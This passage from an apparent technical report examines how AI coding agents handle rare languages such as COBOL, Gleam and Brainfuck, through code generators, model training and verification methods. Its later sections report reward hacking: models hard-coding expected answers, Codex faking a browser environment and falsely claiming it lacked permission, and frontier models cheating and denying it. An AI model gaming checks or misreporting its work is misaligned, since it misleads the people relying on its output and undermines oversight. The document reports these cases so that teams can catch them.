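The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't come up with the idea of a generator. To test this, the researchers turned Claude Opus 4.6's methods into written advice and gave it to three of those agents. The advice covered building a library, storing numbers as decimal digits, testing unusual inputs and correcting the generator instead of its output. In a second test, the agents received the same advice and a small library of working Python code, taken mostly from Claude Opus 4.6's sessions. The library contained no solutions to the problems.

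| Agent | Language | Unaided | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

In Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 problems when given the advice, but it solved 64 with the library, as many as Claude Opus 4.6 solved unaided. The agents usually accepted the advice but couldn't carry it out. Their generators produced faulty code, or they left unusual inputs out of their tests or patched the output by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 remained near zero even with the library's working code.

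The Brainfuck library had tools for laying out memory, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. The Befunge-98 library had only a simulator for checking programs before submission, even though the agents could already run an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 11 to 64 in Befunge-98 is therefore evidence that supplying a convenient testing tool helps, not that supplying generator code does.

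A team could use this finding without adopting generators. Its strongest model could build a library of common operations, which a programmer would check before a cheaper model used it for routine work. In COBOL, the library could consist of ordinary routines for dates, rounding and file handling. Nobody has tested this approach, but it should help for a similar reason, since the cheaper model would no longer have to rebuild the most error-prone parts each time.

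### From Brainfuck to business software

These results are strong evidence that an agent can master a strange language in one session, but weaker evidence that code generators would improve a large COBOL or Racket program.

One reason is that the tasks are small. The hardest problems, such as finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, take a few lines of Python. None has a database, an existing design or requirements that change halfway through. Cells still became hard to manage as problems grew. In the session with looser rules, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that its cell allocation was "getting out of hand" while working on the least common multiple of two numbers, and it changed its algorithm. A generator for a billing system would need a far more careful design.

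A second reason is that Brainfuck has no names, functions or numbers above 255, and the generator supplied all three. COBOL, Fortran, Racket and Gleam already have names, larger numbers and ways to divide a program into parts, so a Python generator would add much less to them. Racket's macros can also produce repetitive code. Consistent with this, the strongest agents in the study mostly wrote Shakespeare programs directly, because the language has named characters and built-in arithmetic, and GPT-5.4 xhigh solved every problem in it.

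Some private languages are closer to Brainfuck than to COBOL. A machine controller might accept only numbered instructions and numbered memory locations, and a configuration format might have no way to reuse a block. In languages like these, a generator could help as much as it did in the study.

The study also counted only problems solved and did not measure how hard the programs would be to maintain. No reviewer could check 24,500 bytes of punctuation line by line. Generated COBOL can be much more readable, but it may still repeat the same 40 lines in a hundred places where a programmer would have written one routine.

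The larger problem is having two versions of the program, the Python generator and the COBOL it produces. Suppose a generated payroll program fails at night, and the COBOL programmer on call corrects it. If a colleague reruns the generator a month later, the correction disappears and the fault returns. To prevent this, everyone has to make changes in the generator, so the COBOL staff have to read Python and trace each error from a line of COBOL back to the Python that produced it. A company that keeps COBOL because its staff know it would lose much of that advantage.

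Generators can also reduce maintenance. If 200 programs contain the same faulty date calculation, one correction to the generator repairs them all. But a mistake in the generator is also more dangerous, because it can put a new fault into 200 programs at once.

### Choosing between direct writing, a generator and a translator

No experiment has compared these methods on business software, so the choice depends on judgement about who will maintain the program and how regular its code is.

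If a rare language has names and functions, the model should by default write it directly, especially if people who know the language will maintain the program. A current frontier model can write a good deal of working COBOL or Fortran, and the staff can review the same code they will have to repair. If the model still makes many mistakes, it is usually worth trying examples and a better checker before a generator, because a generator adds a second version to maintain.

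A generator is a better choice when the code follows a pattern and a table can describe what varies. Record layouts are a good example:

```python
fields = [("POLICY-ID", "X(8)"), ("BALANCE", "S9(7)V99")]

for name, picture in fields:
    print(f"           05  {name:<12} PIC {picture}.")
```

This prints ordinary COBOL:

```cobol
           05  POLICY-ID    PIC X(8).
           05  BALANCE      PIC S9(7)V99.
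```

A programmer can read both the table and the output. The generator could also add up the field lengths and stop with an error if the record is the wrong size, which would catch some of the layout errors that are so damaging in old systems. This approach often works for test data and validation rules too, but usually not for business logic full of exceptions, because the generator ends up as complicated as the program it produces.

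A translator converts source code from one language to another. Unlike the Brainfuck generators, which could produce only what their scripts described, a translator has to handle every program that uses the supported part of the source language. This means reproducing details such as rounding, text handling and errors in cases its authors haven't seen. That effort makes sense if a company has hundreds of pricing rules in Python, expects to keep changing them there, and has to run them on a system that accepts only a private language. Restricting the rules to a small part of Python would make the translator much easier to build and test.

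For a single program, having the agent translate it once is simpler. The team can then maintain the translation and archive the original. In the chess experiment, Codex's COBOL translation of a Java engine played about as well as the best COBOL engine built from scratch.

A team can also use a generator once, delete it and treat the output as normal source code, provided the output is readable. If the team keeps the generator, it should store the generator with the output, mark the generated files clearly and have the build check that rerunning the generator produces exactly the same files. That check would reveal the night-time payroll correction before anyone overwrote it.

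A team that wants a generator should ask for the script and its tests along with the generated code. Otherwise, the team may receive thousands of lines of output that it has no practical way to change.

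## Training a model on the language

Further training changes a model's parameters, so the model retains what it learns, unlike when it is only given a syntax guide or a compiler. But a team can usually train only open models, whose developers publish the parameters, and the best frontier models are closed.

### When training is worth considering

Training makes the most sense for a private language. The next frontier model will probably be better at Gleam, but its training data won't include a language whose code never left the company. Training also makes more sense when the model is used heavily. The Cangjie guide added more than 2,000 tokens to each request, which hardly matters for a few large tasks a day but adds up in an editor that requests a suggestion whenever a programmer pauses. The editor also needs a small, fast model, because a suggestion that takes five seconds comes too late.

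Some companies can't send their code to an outside provider, so they can't use GPT-6 Astra. Their alternative to a trained open model is the same model without the training. A team that can use a frontier model and mainly wants to make large changes to a COBOL system has little reason to start by training a model.

### Learning from a small amount of code

The two simplest methods use code that already exists. Further pre-training continues the model's initial training, now using whole files in the new language. Fine-tuning uses function descriptions paired with correct code, and the model learns to write the code from the description.

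Giagnorio and colleagues tried both further pre-training and fine-tuning on Gleam and MoonBit. For further pre-training, they used the official documentation and every suitable file they could collect, which came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. At ten tokens a line, the MoonBit collection would be well over a million lines. Fine-tuning could use only functions with a proper description, which left 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. The researchers removed files that contained solutions to the test problems.

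To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of parameters W, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a fixed scale s, so the model uses W + sBA. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million parameters, but at the size they chose, its correction has only 131,000.

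The table gives pass@1 on McEval-Hard for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B after training and with two kinds of prompting. In one, the prompt included the five most similar functions from the fine-tuning collection. In the other, a small model planned the solution, searched the documentation for each step and summarized what it found.

| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples | 1.3% | 5.8% |
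| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Manual written for these problems | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |

Further pre-training also worked on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, and scores averaged nearly 16% across the two models and two languages. The researchers attribute its advantage over fine-tuning to the larger amount of text it can use. The amount of text can't be the only influence on the scores, because the model scored twice as high in MoonBit as in the other language with half as many tokens.

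The manual tested how far prompting could go. The researchers selected the documentation pages that the benchmark's problems required, and GPT-4.1 condensed them into a short reference with examples. A real team couldn't tailor a manual to problems it hasn't seen yet, but even with that advantage, the manual barely helped on the hard problems.

These results differ sharply from those in Cangjie, where a short guide raised GPT-5's score by 46 points. Easier problems explain some of the difference, since on HumanEval the manual raised Qwen 2.5 Coder's score in MoonBit from 11% to 32%. Qwen 2.5 Coder is also older and smaller than GPT-5 and may make poorer use of a manual. There is good evidence that training works better than prompting for open models of this size, but the same shouldn't be assumed for frontier models. The methods in the table also didn't give the model access to a compiler.

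### Restoring the ability to follow instructions

Developers usually release an open model in two versions. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruct version has also been trained to follow requests. Further pre-training can damage the ability to follow requests, so Giagnorio and colleagues applied it only to base models. The resulting models have learned some Gleam but are poor assistants. If a programmer asks one to rewrite a function without recursion, it may just continue the text.

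Repeating the instruction training would be expensive, and developers rarely publish the data for it. The researchers instead copied its effect with simple arithmetic:

M_new = M_bk + (M_i − M_b)

Here M_b is the original base model, M_i is the instruct model the developer made from it, and M_bk is the base model after further pre-training on the new language. The calculation applies to each parameter separately. If a parameter is 0.50 in M_b, 0.56 in M_i and 0.47 in M_bk, its new value is 0.53. The calculation can run on an ordinary processor and requires no more training.

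The new version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 26.1% of the hard problems in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit, the best results in the study. Qwen 3 8B rose from 4.4% to 22.3% in Gleam but stayed at about 20% in MoonBit. With this method, the 8B model outperformed Qwen 3 32B with any of the other methods.

The smaller model's syntax errors in MoonBit rose from 545 to 1,863, although it solved at least as many problems overall on two of the three benchmarks and almost as many on the third. The researchers suspect that a small model doesn't have the capacity to improve at everything. A compiler would report the syntax errors, so an agent might be able to correct many of them, but the study didn't test this.

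The method requires all three versions of a model to have the same size and structure, and some models lack one of them. Qwen 3, for instance, had no 32B base version. The trained models' scores are close to the lowest that the study's untrained models achieved in low-resource languages, and the best trained model still failed two-thirds of the hard functions.

### Training examples made by translation

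When too little code exists to train on, a team can have a model write more, but a model that doesn't know the language writes bad examples. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2024) introduced MultiPL-T, an influential method for avoiding this problem.

The researchers started with well-documented Python functions from public code. A model wrote tests for each function, and they kept the functions whose tests passed and covered most of the code. A model then translated each function into the rare language, often several times. A conventional program translated the tests, for example by turning a check that `is_prime(7)` returns `True` into its Racket equivalent. The researchers discarded every translation that failed its tests and fine-tuned models on the rest.

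The process began with 133,168 Python functions and produced 37,592 in R and 40,489 in Racket, less than a third of the original number in each language. Cassano and colleagues found that the tests were essential, since unchecked synthetic code didn't help with low-resource languages. They also found that training for longer on the scarce existing code could make a model worse.

MultiPL-T is now mainly of historical interest because the models behind it are several generations old. The method needs a model that can translate correctly at least occasionally, and Giagnorio and colleagues ruled it out for Gleam and MoonBit because theirs couldn't. A current frontier model with a guide and a compiler could probably produce usable translations in many such languages. A company would first have to check whether the provider allows customers to train other models on its output. Restrictions on such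 training kept Cassano and colleagues from using some stronger models when they began.

### Why one method doesn't suit every model

The MultiPL-T data made it possible to compare training and prompting at different model sizes. *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, January 2025) tested three kinds of prompt and two kinds of training on R and Racket. The table shows the best pass@1 result of each kind, in percent, for the DeepSeek Coder family.

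| Model size | Language | Unaided | Best prompting | Best training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | R | 13.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| 1B | Racket | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| 7B | R | 29.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 |
| 7B | Racket | 20.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| 33B | R | 30.2 | 38.3 | 25.8 |
| 33B | Racket | 32.5 | 36.3 | 28.0 |

Training more than doubled the smallest model's Racket score but made the largest model worse in both languages. The comparison slightly favored training, because the researchers saved three versions of each trained model and reported whichever scored best on the benchmark. This makes the largest model's decline more convincing.

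The researchers suggest that there was too little data to update such a large model usefully. The data's quality may also have been a cause, since a 15B model wrote it. Neither explanation is complete, because Cassano and colleagues improved the 34B and 70B Code Llama models using data from the same source.

The effect of fine-tuning probably depends on what the model already knows as well as on its size. Fine-tuning helped a 32B model in Gleam, where it had almost no ability to begin with, and hurt a 33B model in R, where it could already solve 30% of the problems. A frontier model that writes fairly good COBOL is more like the 33B model in R. If a provider offers to fine-tune one, the team should compare the result with the original model given good examples in its prompt.

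### Examples made from documentation or a grammar

A company with little code may still have complete documentation. In *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages*, McKenna, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a strong model the documentation for Excel formulas and had it write textbook-style demonstrations of each library function. Training weaker models on these demonstrations made them better at answering questions about tables and had advantages over standard retrieval.

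*CodeRise* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the language's formal grammar, the complete set of rules for what counts as a valid program. The first stageuses the grammar to guide a model as it writes its first examples, and steers it towards different parts of the library to vary them. The second stage trains the model to write increasingly complex programs without seeing the grammar, correcting its own errors over several turns.

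In the reported tests on Tengo, a small scripting language, and Janet, a dialect of Lisp, the method significantly outperformed both prompting and other training methods. A company that designed its own language should already have the grammar, because its compiler needs one. But a grammar describes only which code is syntactically valid, so rules about what the code means still have to come from documentation or tests.

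### Rewarding programs that work

Reinforcement learning needs problems with tests that software can run, but it doesn't need example solutions. *Agnostics* makes this practical in almost any language by testing only a program's output. A model rewrites existing Python problems so that a solution reads text and prints an answer. The same tests then work for Lua, Fortran or a private language, and a short configuration file specifies how to install the compiler and run a program.

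For each problem, the model writes 32 programs. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then compares each reward R_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the 32 rewards) / standard deviation of the 32 rewards

If two of the 32 programs pass, each gets a value of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. Training makes the choices in the successful programs more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. If all 32 fail, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

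A model that knows almost nothing of a language could therefore solve no training problems and never improve. For Fortran and OCaml, the researchers collected some of the model's faulty programs and had OpenAI's o3 turn the mistakes into 10 to 20 sentences of advice, which they added to the prompt during training. Only 0.09% of the untrained Qwen 3 4B's attempts at the Fortran training problems succeeded, but that was enough for training to start from.

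The table shows pass@1 on programming-contest problems before and after training, in percent. The models no longer had the advice.

| Language | Qwen 3 4B before | Qwen 3 4B after | Qwen 3 8B before | Qwen 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 11 | 25 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 9 | 25 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 0 | 17 |

In Fortran, the trained 4B model beat the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 6%, or 12% with extended reasoning. Fine-tuning the small model on 1,987 of Claude Sonnet 4's Fortran answers brought it to only 3%.

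The gains came mostly from better knowledge of the language. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic flaws rose from 18% to 25%, probably because deeper mistakes are easier to see when a program has fewer basic ones.

The reward has to be strict. When the researchers also rewarded programs for running without an error, the model learned to write empty programs. When they rewarded programs for passing the tests shown in the problem description, it copied the expected answers into its code. A company that trains on its own tests should expect the same behavior and keep some tests out of the training.

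*Agnostics* suits a private language well, because it requires a compiler and problems with known answers, but not existing code in the language. Many COBOL batch jobs read one file and write another, so their old inputs and outputs could serve as tests. It is unknown whether the method helps with large programs, because the researchers trained only models of up to 8B parameters on short contest problems. Two models of 3B or less did not improve at all.

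### A small model for code completion

Work on Pharo, a Smalltalk-derived language with about 2,000 public repositories, is an example of training for speed. Pharo's editor could suggest only one token at a time, and Kier, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language*, wanted a model that could complete whole statements on a programmer's own computer.

They found 748 suitable repositories and tried to load each one into recent versions of Pharo. After discarding those that failed or used a different file format, they had 415, containing 387,159 methods (Pharo's term for functions). In the first training step, the model mostly filled in a missing piece of a method, such as a complete expression. In the second, the gap began at a random point and ran to the end of the statement, which is closer to what happens when a programmer stops typing.

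The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval problems translated into Pharo, in percent.

| Model | Complete expression missing | Gap from a random point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, untrained | 71.1 | 45.2 |
| After the first step | 89.1 | 27.7 |
| After both steps | 89.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 92.0 | 45.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.1 | 51.5 |

After only the first step, the model did much worse on the more realistic task than it had before any training. A team could easily miss such a decline if its tests were more like its training exercises than its programmers' work.

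The fully trained 7B model beat a model almost 70 times its size at that task and did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also tested the models on real changes from public projects, scoring how similar each model's code was to what the programmer had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83 out of 100 and the trained model scored 76, though Claude may have seen those projects in training. The trained model scored only 60 when the prompt left out the other methods that the programmer had changed at the same time.

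A compressed version of the 7B model needs 4.4 gigabytes of memory. It took about 1.3 seconds per suggestion on recent Apple processors and half a second on a gaming graphics card. A trained 3B model took 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. These speeds are practical for a code editor, although no programmers had yet used the models in their daily work.

Kier and colleagues report that they spent much more effort on collecting and parsing the code and on building the tests than on training. A company should budget accordingly and expect to need people who know the language well.

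### A trained small model or a newer frontier model

Nearly all of these gains come from small models on short problems. Meanwhile, frontier models have improved from 27% to 87% on MultiLangBench without any effort from their users. A team that spends six months training a model for a public language may find that a newly released frontier model outperforms their own.

For new languages, too, a strong model with good tools is hard to beat, even without extra training on the language. Shen and colleagues' Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent solved 82% of their HumanEval problems in Cangjie, while the best trained model in the Gleam study solved 56% of its HumanEval problems. The languages differ, and the trained model had a single attempt and no compiler, so the gap doesn't measure the value of training.

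A trained open model could also use the same compiler and guide, and it would start with fewer errors to correct. Nobody has published a comparison of this combination with a current frontier agent on large programs in a private language, so a team has to run its own. Both systems should be given the same tools and hidden tests. If the code can't leave the company, the fair comparison is between the open model before and after training.

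### How a trained model ages

Training teaches a model the language as it was when the team collected the code. Suppose a company renames its `charge` command to `bill` and removes the old name. A model that wasn't trained on the language can use the new name as soon as it is given an updated guide. The trained model learned from thousands of examples of `charge` and may keep writing it even when given the same guide. A compiler will catch that mistake, but it won't catch one caused by a change in meaning, such as when a command that used to round amounts now cuts off the extra digits.

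Leaving outdated code out of the training data, as was done for Gleam and Pharo, gives a model current knowledge of the language at first, but that knowledge goes out of date as the language changes. A fast-changing language like MoonBit could require retraining several times a year, while a stable Fortran dialect might not require it for many years.

The underlying model also becomes outdated. A team that trained Qwen 2.5 Coder in 2025 can't transfer the result to a newer model with a different architecture and has to train again. But Kier and colleagues point out that their data, parsers and tests can be reused for a newer model. A company should therefore treat those as the lasting investment, record which version of the language each example uses, and test every new frontier model on the same problems before paying for another round of training.

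## Checking the delivered software

Training or a newer frontier model may reduce the number of mistakes, but a team still has to find the rest. If the program is in Python, almost any of the team's programmers can review it, and free tools can check types, flag suspicious code and generate tests. A bank may have only two people who read COBOL well, and a private language has only the tools its owner wrote. A fault that a reviewer would notice at once in Python can therefore reach users when the program is written in a rare language.

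Many checks don't require anyone to read the language. A programmer who knows no COBOL can write a Python script that runs a COBOL program on an input file and compares its output with the correct result. It makes sense to do these checks first and save experts' time for questions only they can answer.

| Check, in order | Faults it finds | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean build by an independent person | Missing files, undeclared tools, the wrong compiler, code in a forbidden language | Wrong behavior |
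| Hidden tests | Missing features, misread requirements | Cases the test's author didn't think of |
| Differential testing against a reference | Small differences in output, including in undocumented behavior | Errors that both programs share |
| Randomly generated inputs | Failures on unusual combinations of values | Cases the generator never produces |
| Load and failure tests | Slowness, full tables, work lost or repeated after a crash | Wrong answers in normal use |
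| Expert review | Poor structure, duplicated rules, code that is hard to maintain | Small errors in long calculations |

### Clean builds and hidden tests

The person who does the clean build should not have worked with the agent, because anyone who did may have installed a missing library weeks earlier and forgotten it. The builder needs an empty machine, the source files and the written instructions, and should delete any compiled files so that the build can't reuse them. The builder should use the compiler the team will use in production.

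Hidden tests can be too strict as well as too weak. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects are often too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. A test for a billing program should check the invoice, not the name of an internal routine, or it will fail correct programs that are organized differently.

Agents usually deliver their own tests, and these need checking too. If an agent fixes a bug, its new test should fail on the unfixed program. Cognition's benchmark includes this check in its grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The check works in any language and needs no special tools.

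Running the tests on the unfixed code matters because many would pass there too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make open-source software faster, found that the tests in most merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Ordinary tests of a speed improvement should pass on both versions, since the program's answers don't change. Such tests can show that the fix did no harm, but not that it made anything faster.

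A new program has no older version to compare against, so the team can check the tests by running them on deliberately faulty copies. Someone changes a `>` to `>=`, deletes a condition or swaps two fields, then rebuilds the program and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests don't cover the rule that was changed. Twenty such changes take an afternoon, and a script can make most of them by replacing text.

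### Comparing the program with a reference

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. In a migration, the old program serves as the reference, so nobody has to work out the correct answers by hand. It also suits a repair, where the outputs should differ only in the cases the repair was meant to change.

Both programs need the same starting data, input files and system date. The comparison should cover everything they produce, including database changes, error codes and forgotten output files. If a report includes the time it was printed, the team should mask that field and compare the rest exactly.

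The old program may itself be wrong. If it has overcharged a group of customers since 1998, a faithful migration will do the same, and comparing the two programs' outputs will not reveal the error. Someone responsible for the business rule has to decide whether to keep a known fault. Migrating first and correcting the fault later as a separate change is usually safer, because the team can then explain every difference in the output.

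If a program has no predecessor to compare it with, the team can have another person or a different model write a simple reference version in Python from the same requirements. The reference version can be slow and have no user interface, because it only needs to produce answers for comparison. Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than agreement with a predecessor, since both may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

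### A rounding error that ordinary tests miss

Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, counts arithmetic precision among the real tests of a migration. Imagine a COBOL program that charges a fee of 1.5% on each payment:

```cobol
01  AMOUNT  PIC 9(7)V99.
01  FEE     PIC 9(6)V99.

COMPUTE FEE ROUNDED = AMOUNT * 0.015
```

The word `ROUNDED` makes COBOL round to the nearest cent, and by default an exact half-cent goes up. An agent migrates the program to Java:

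```java
fee = amount.multiply(new BigDecimal("0.015"))
            .setScale(2, RoundingMode.HALF_EVEN);
```

The code uses exact decimals and rounds to two places. Its `HALF_EVEN` mode rounds an exact half-cent to the nearest even cent, which is common in finance and the default in Python's `round`. The two programs give different results only when the fee ends in exactly half a cent and the cent before it is even.

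| Payment | Exact fee | COBOL | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.99 | $0.29985 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| $80.00 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| $121.00 | $1.815 | $1.82 | $1.82 |
| $250.10 | $3.7515 | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| $123.00 | $1.845 | $1.85 | $1.84 |

A programmer could easily write the first four as tests and conclude that rounding works. Only the last exposes the fault, even though the third includes an exact half-cent.

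The programs calculate different fees for payments of $3, $7, $11 and every fourth dollar after that, or one in 400 possible amounts. If a nightly file has 200,000 payments with evenly spread amounts, about 500 fees will be a cent too low. Real files contain many whole-dollar payments, so the number could be much higher.

To find the fault, the team runs both programs on last night's file and prints each payment with different fees:

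```
payment    COBOL    Java
   7.00     0.11    0.10
 123.00     1.85    1.84
 407.00     6.11    6.10
```

All the payments are whole dollars and all the exact fees end in half a cent, which points to the rounding rule. Replacing `HALF_EVEN` with `HALF_UP` should empty the list.

The comparison has to be exact and cover each record. A script that ignored one-cent differences would miss every error. Comparing totals wouldn't help much either. If the average payment is $80, the night's fees total about $240,000 and the error is $5, or 0.002%, which someone could dismiss as noise.

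### Randomly generated inputs

Old production files contain the cases that have already happened. A generator can add others by filling each field of a record with random values, including zeros, the largest number that fits, negative amounts, blank names and February 29. Each record goes through both programs, and a script saves any input that makes their outputs differ.

The chance of catching the rounding fault depends heavily on the number of inputs. A test with 100 random amounts has a 78% chance of missing it. With 10,000, the team should expect about 25 differences, and the chance of missing the fault is negligible. Once the comparison is automatic, running 10,000 inputs takes almost no extra effort.

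Without a reference program, the team needs rules that must hold for any input. For example, a ledger's debits must equal its credits, running the same refund request twice must not refund the customer twice, and the program must not crash. These rules catch fewer errors than a full comparison with a reference program, because a program can balance its ledger and still charge the wrong customer.

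In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu makes a strong case for random testing. Luu worked at Centaur, a hardware company where about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests for roughly 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. The company wrote almost no tests by hand and did no code review by default. Luu reports that others who tried a similar approach with agents immediately found faults in their own software, including some that the agents had missed when only asked to look for bugs.

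Luu considers this approach better than any process that depends on review. If so, it would help a team with few COBOL reviewers, because the team can write the generator in Python. But the evidence is mostly personal experience, and chip designers know what their chip should do much more precisely than a bank knows what a 30-year-old billing program should do.

Generators can also miss some of the program's branches. If a special rate applies only to customers with the code `X7`, a generator that picks random letters and digits will rarely produce it. The team should therefore measure which branches the tests reach and add inputs for the rest. In the migration that Lingamneni studied, 8% of the internal program's branches remained untested even after this kind of work.

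### Load, crashes and restarts

A program that gives correct answers on a thousand records can still fail on a million. COBOL's fixed-size tables add to this risk because many compilers check table limits only when a programmer turns that option on. If a table has room for 5,000 branches and the bank opens its 5,001st, the program may write into neighboring memory and keep running. A load test should use the largest file the team expects in the next few years, with the limit checks turned on for at least one run.

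The team should also interrupt the program on purpose. If a job stops after sending 60,000 of 100,000 payments, it must send only the remaining 40,000 when it restarts. Similar tests include filling the disk, cutting the database connection and delivering the same message twice. Agents may overlook such failures because the requirements seldom mention them, and hidden tests based on the requirements won't cover them either.

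A claim about speed needs a measurement that others can repeat. In a pilot for *Merged, Not Measured*, the researchers reran a sample of fixes that maintainers had rejected. The claimed improvement reappeared in a quarter of them and did not appear in more than half. Most of the failures were on workloads that an agent had built for the rerun, so some of those fixes may have worked on the original workload. Timing the program on the team's own files avoids this doubt.

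### What the experts should read

By this stage, the experts don't need to look for missing files or wrong totals, so they can judge whether the program is divided sensibly, whether each business rule appears in one place, and whether they could change the code in an emergency. They should also read the most important calculations and every place where the agent ignored an error.

Lu and colleagues describe a fault that no test of behavior would find. The agent had to create one function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it everywhere. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result looks the same to a user, but if a maintainer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there.

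A COBOL program might have the same weakness if it read the interest rate from a shared table in nine places but hard-coded it in a tenth, and it would pass every test until the rate changed.

If nobody on the team can read the language well, a different model can write a description of the program for people to compare with the requirements. This helps, but it is a poor substitute for a reader who knows the language well, because the description can omit a condition, as happened with the payment rule for claims. Hiring an outside expert for two days may cost less than a single fault.

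### How often code that passes its tests is still wrong

Researchers have measured this mainly in Python. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench's 500 Python issues by creating faulty variations of the correct solutions and adding tests that rejected them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 agent-written changes that had previously passed, or about 20%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

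Some of those rejections could have been mistakes. Before the final count, the researchers found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the reference solution, and they revised or removed those tests. They also read 100 of the rejected changes and found that 47 had incorrect logic and another 35 handled the main case but not the unusual ones, so most of the rejections were probably justified.

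Code can also resolve an issue and still be unacceptable to the project. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 303 repair tasks built from requirements that reviewers raised in real projects. In one of these projects, the Python library Pydantic, a contributor added a feature by changing a public data format. The feature worked, but the change would have broken other people's code, so the reviewer suggested adding a parameter instead.

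Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the behavioral tests, and 221 of these repairs (34%) broke the reviewer's requirement. The researchers chose tasks where a repair could pass the tests and still break the requirement, so the rate for ordinary work may be lower. It could also be higher, because these agents had the requirement in writing, and agents working on an old COBOL system often wouldn't.

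Small omissions accumulate when an agent keeps extending the same program. In results published by Orlanski, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8% of checkpoints but passed every test at only 21.5%. Newer models have replaced that model, but the gap shows why a demonstration of a program's main features is weak evidence that the rest works.

Merge rates are harder to interpret because people can often merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that projects merged 41% of agents' performance fixes and 80% of those by people. When the researchers counted only fixes merged by someone other than the author, the figures were 39% for agents and 35% for people, so the overall gap is weak evidence about whose code was better.

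Cognition's benchmark, which tests whether code changes are fit to merge, gives more direct evidence. In June 2026, the best model scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The versions may not be strictly comparable, because the revised one gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes this change and notes that version 2.0 has since replaced the revised version. A solution without a blocking fault can still lose points for code quality, so the share of solutions without a blocking fault must be at least as high as the score.

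These results don't give a rate for any low-resource language. SWE-ABS and SWE-Gate cover only Python, and Cognition's benchmark covers more languages but combines them in its headline scores. The closest evidence for COBOL comes from Legacy-Bench, where wrong programs passed many of their tests and agents nearly always treated their failures as successes. Weak tests probably hide at least as many faults in COBOL as in Python, since popular Python projects have unusually good tests, but nobody has measured this.

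### Cheating and false reports of success

The faults described so far could all be honest mistakes. An agent can also produce work meant only to pass the check, for example by editing the tests, recognizing their inputs or faking evidence. Researchers call this reward hacking, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and a trick can earn the same reward as real work.

Luu describes asking Codex, running an older model, to find which change to a program had introduced a fault in its user interface. After several obviously wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and claimed to have confirmed it with a test. Luu asked for a video made in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video from a simpler browser setup.

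The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious and tried both versions by hand. The change had not caused the fault, and Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced the expected failure. The next change Codex named was the one that had caused the fault, and Luu says the agent still saved a lot of time.

Someone therefore has to check any video, log or table of passed tests that an agent provides. The useful evidence is a command that another person can run on a clean copy of the program, with inputs they can change. This matters more in a low-resource language, because fewer people can tell from the code that a test is artificial.

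Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

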